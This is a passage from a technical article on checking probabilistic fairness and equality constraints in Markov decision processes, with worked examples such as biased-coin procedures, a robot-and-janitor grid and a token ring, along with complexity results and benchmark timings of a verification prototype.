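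1. It lists the probabilities in the constraint and sorts them by start state and environment strategy. Probabilities that share both go into one calculation. Here, the two survival probabilities do.
2. It adds a record to each state of which targets the run has already reached. The targets are "A's patient has survived" and "B's patient has survived", so there are up to four copies of each state.
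3. It gives the run a reward the first time it reaches each target. The reward is the target's weight in the constraint, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. The record prevents the run from collecting the same reward twice.
4. It computes the highest and lowest expected reward that any environment strategy can produce.
5. If there are several calculations, it adds up their highest rewards and their lowest rewards. It then compares the two totals with the limit.

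Each target contributes its weight times the probability of reaching it, so the expected reward is p − (p − 0.01) = 0.01 at every staffing level, and its maximum and minimum are both 0.01. Correlation between the two patients' outcomes doesn't affect the expected reward, just as it doesn't affect expected costs.

A constraint on a ratio also fits this scheme. "B's probability is at least 95% of A's" becomes a reward of +1 for B and −0.95 for A, with a minimum expected reward of 0. The method doesn't cover constraints on a product of two probabilities, because a product is not a weighted sum.

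Gerlach and colleagues illustrate the method with John von Neumann's trick for getting a fair result from a biased coin. The user tosses the coin twice and takes the first result if the two differ. Otherwise, the user starts again. If the bias never changes, "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" are equally likely, so the result is fair.

Now suppose the environment can choose a new bias for every toss, with the probability of a 0 anywhere from 0.59 to 0.61. To favour 0, it uses 0.61 for the first toss of each pair and 0.59 for the second. The pair "0 then 1" then has probability 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.2501, and "1 then 0" has probability 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.2301. After dividing by their sum, the user gets 0 with probability 0.521 and 1 with probability 0.479. The gap of about 0.042 breaks a requirement of exact equality but meets a limit of 0.05. In a variant where the user tosses 20 times and takes the first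 result if there are equally many 0s and 1s, the environment can push the gap above 0.1.

### Shared and separate environment strategies

Some constraints compare what happens under two environment strategies. In one benchmark, a robot follows a fixed route along the bottom edge of a grid and up the right side, while a janitor moves around and may block it. The constraint requires the robot's chance of arriving to be nearly the same whatever the janitor does.

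This optimization splits into two parts, so the verifier computes the robot's highest and lowest chance of arriving separately and subtracts one from the other. If the janitor starts in the corner where the robot's route ends, it can't stop the robot, and the constraint holds. If the janitor starts one cell away, it can always stop the robot, and the constraint fails.

When each party faces its own environment strategy, a published number can also split the check again. A's value is at most B's under every pair of strategies exactly when A's highest value is at most B's lowest. Given any number between those two values, one check can confirm that A's value never exceeds it and another that B's value never falls below it.

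Writing a single strategy into the constraint doesn't always make the uncertainty shared. Gerlach and colleagues show that if two probabilities have different start states, one strategy with memory can match any two separate strategies, because it can remember where the run started. Suppose the hospital model covers one patient per run, and the start state records the patient's group. A single environment strategy can then provide full staffing for group A and minimum staffing for group B, so the worst gap in that model really is 0.11.

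The right figure depends on the hospital. If its staffing can respond to a patient's group, the limit should cover the gap of 0.11. If all patients share the same staff, the model has to include this constraint, for example by putting both patients in the same run. Requiring a strategy without memory helps only if patients from both groups reach the same state before the staffing is chosen, and it can make the problem harder to solve.

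### Which comparisons are hard

The table shows how hard it is to find a strategy under which two probabilities have a given relationship. The strategy may belong to the environment or to a policy that is still being chosen. A problem is "strongly" NP-complete if it remains NP-complete even when the numbers in the model are small.

| Does some strategy make … | With memory and chance | With neither |
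|---|---|---|
| two probabilities exactly equal? | Polynomial time | Strongly NP-complete |
| two probabilities differ by at most ε? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| one at least as high as the other, or the gap more than ε, with one strategy for both? | Polynomial time | In NP, with polynomial special cases |
| one at least as high as the other, or the gap more than ε, with a strategy for each? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

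The hospital requires the gap to be at most 0.02 under every environment strategy. This requirement fails exactly when some strategy makes the gap more than 0.02, so checking it takes polynomial time if the environment may use memory and randomness.

Searching for a strategy that achieves exact equality is easy when strategies can use memory and randomness, because one strategy can mix two others. In one example, the weighted sum that should equal 0 ranges from −1 to 0.25 across strategies. A strategy that randomly chooses at the start to follow either the lowest-scoring strategy, with probability 20%, or the highest-scoring one, with probability 80%, gets exactly 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.

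Without memory or chance, the strategy has to hit the right value directly. To prove that this is hard, Gerlach and colleagues turn a map into a Markov decision process. For a map of four towns, the model works as follows:

- With probability ½, the run starts in a given town. The strategy can then drive to a neighbouring town or stop. Each drive succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise ends the run. Stopping reaches target A.
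- With the remaining probability ½, the run enters a part of the model without choices, which makes the overall probability of reaching target B exactly 1/16.

To also reach A with probability 1/16, the strategy must make exactly three drives before stopping, since ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16. A strategy without memory or randomness always does the same thing in the same town, so if it returned to a town, it would repeat the same loop and never stop. The three drives must therefore visit all four towns once each. Deciding whether a map allows such a route is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. A strategy with memory could drive back and forth between two towns and stop after the third drive.

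A trained network that sees only the current state and always takes the highest-scoring action is a memoryless, deterministic strategy. Finding such a network with exactly equal outcomes for two groups can therefore be very hard, but checking a given network requires computing only two values, one for each group.

The number of targets also matters, because the number of possible records can double with each one, as it did for the office robot's rooms. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in PSPACE. Gerlach and colleagues identify three cases that still take polynomial time when strategies can use memory and chance:

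- The number of different targets is at most some fixed number.
- A run never leaves a target once it gets there, so the state itself shows which target it reached.
- Each probability has its own strategy.

### Several comparisons at once

The verifier can check several comparisons one at a time if they must all hold under every environment strategy. But if a policy is still being chosen and must meet all of them, a single calculation has to include them all, as for the server with two clients.

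Gerlach and colleagues give the example of simulating a die with biased coins. Two known procedures, the fast dice roller and the Knuth–Yao algorithm, use fair coins to produce the numbers 1 to 6 with equal probability. They ask whether someone can choose the biases so that all six numbers are still about equally likely when each toss instead gives a 0 with a probability between 0.59 and 0.61. The smallest tolerance that works is about 0.13 for the fast dice roller and about 0.15 for the Knuth–Yao algorithm. Both are large compared with the ideal probability of 1/6, or about 0.167.

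The calculation is a linear program, like the one for the two clients, if each comparison requires two values to be equal, nearly equal or in a certain order. It becomes harder if some comparisons require a gap of more than ε, because each of these means "A is well above B, or B is well above A". With 20 such comparisons, there can be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to try. Even with a single target that runs never leave, the problem is then strongly NP-complete. (An overview table in the 2026 paper gives the results for equal and for widely separated probabilities the other way round, but the theorem and its proof support the version here.)

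The parties may also need to be treated equally in the long run. In a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon, computers in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge until only one is left. The usual check is that the ring reaches a single token with probability 1. A faulty version in which one computer never passes its token on also satisfies this check, even though that computer ends up holding the only token forever.

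Gerlach and colleagues instead require each computer to hold a token infinitely often with the same probability as its neighbour. The original protocol passes and the faulty one fails. Comparing neighbours is enough to check that all the probabilities are exactly equal. If a tolerance is allowed, small differences can add up, so ten parties that each differ from the next by 0.02 could have a gap of 0.18 between the first and the last.

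There is no need here to remember which computers have held a token, because each must hold one again and again. The general problem is NP-complete for conditions of this kind and probably harder for targets that a run has to reach only once.

### Run times compared with general tools

Gerlach and colleagues built a prototype on top of Storm and compared it with HyperProb and HyperPAYNT. These two tools accept a much wider range of constraints but consider only strategies that use neither memory nor randomness. The tests ran on one core of a laptop with a time limit of one hour. The table shows some of the 2025 results.

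| Problem | States | Prototype | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT | Same question for all tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair result from 20 tosses | 383 | Under 1 s | Timeout | Under 1 s | Yes |
| Fair result from 200 tosses | 39,803 | 3 s | Timeout | Timeout | Yes |
| Robot and janitor, 100-by-100 grid | 994,803 | 6 s | Not supported | Timeout | Yes |
| Encryption with a 4-bit key | 423 | Under 1 s | 3,055 s | Under 1 s | No |
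| Encryption with a 12-bit key | 307,175 | 20 s | Out of memory | Timeout | No |
| Program with a secret input | 60,012 | Under 1 s | Out of memory | 1,076 s | No |
| Robot in the "train" maze | 48 | Under 1 s | Timeout | 14 s | No |

The encryption problems test whether an attacker who times the calculation can learn something about the key. The prototype compared two keys at one value of the attacker's counter. It found a difference, which is enough to show a leak, but proving there is no leak would require many more comparisons. Building the model took nearly all of the 20 seconds for the 12-bit key.

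The last column matters because a constraint can hold for every strategy that uses neither memory nor randomness and still fail for a more general one. In the maze problems, the constraint is that a robot always has at least as good a chance of reaching its goal from one starting place as from another. In four of the seven mazes, including "train", this holds for all the restricted strategies but not for all general ones. On these problems, the times compare tools that check different sets of strategies. The first three rows are a fairer test because the restriction doesn't change the result there.

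The number of states is an unreliable guide to run time. The prototype took 48 seconds on the robot and janitor model, which has almost 8 million states, but about 23 minutes on the coin problem with 500 tosses, which has 249,503. The coin model has many loops, which slow down the approximation of expected rewards.

Running times also depend on the version of Storm. When Gerlach and colleagues repeated the tests for the 2026 paper, the coin problem with 400 tosses took about 29 minutes instead of three and a half, and the one with 500 tosses timed out. They attribute the slowdown to changes in Storm, since their own code for these problems was the same. The prototype was still much faster than the other two tools on the larger problems. It checked a token ring with about a million states in just over nine minutes, while HyperProb timed out on a faulty ring with 512 states.

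By default, the prototype approximates expected rewards to within about one part in a million. It allows for this error when comparing them with the limit, so it may return "inconclusive" if the two are almost equal. The parties can then switch to exact arithmetic, which may be much slower, or agree on a slightly different limit.
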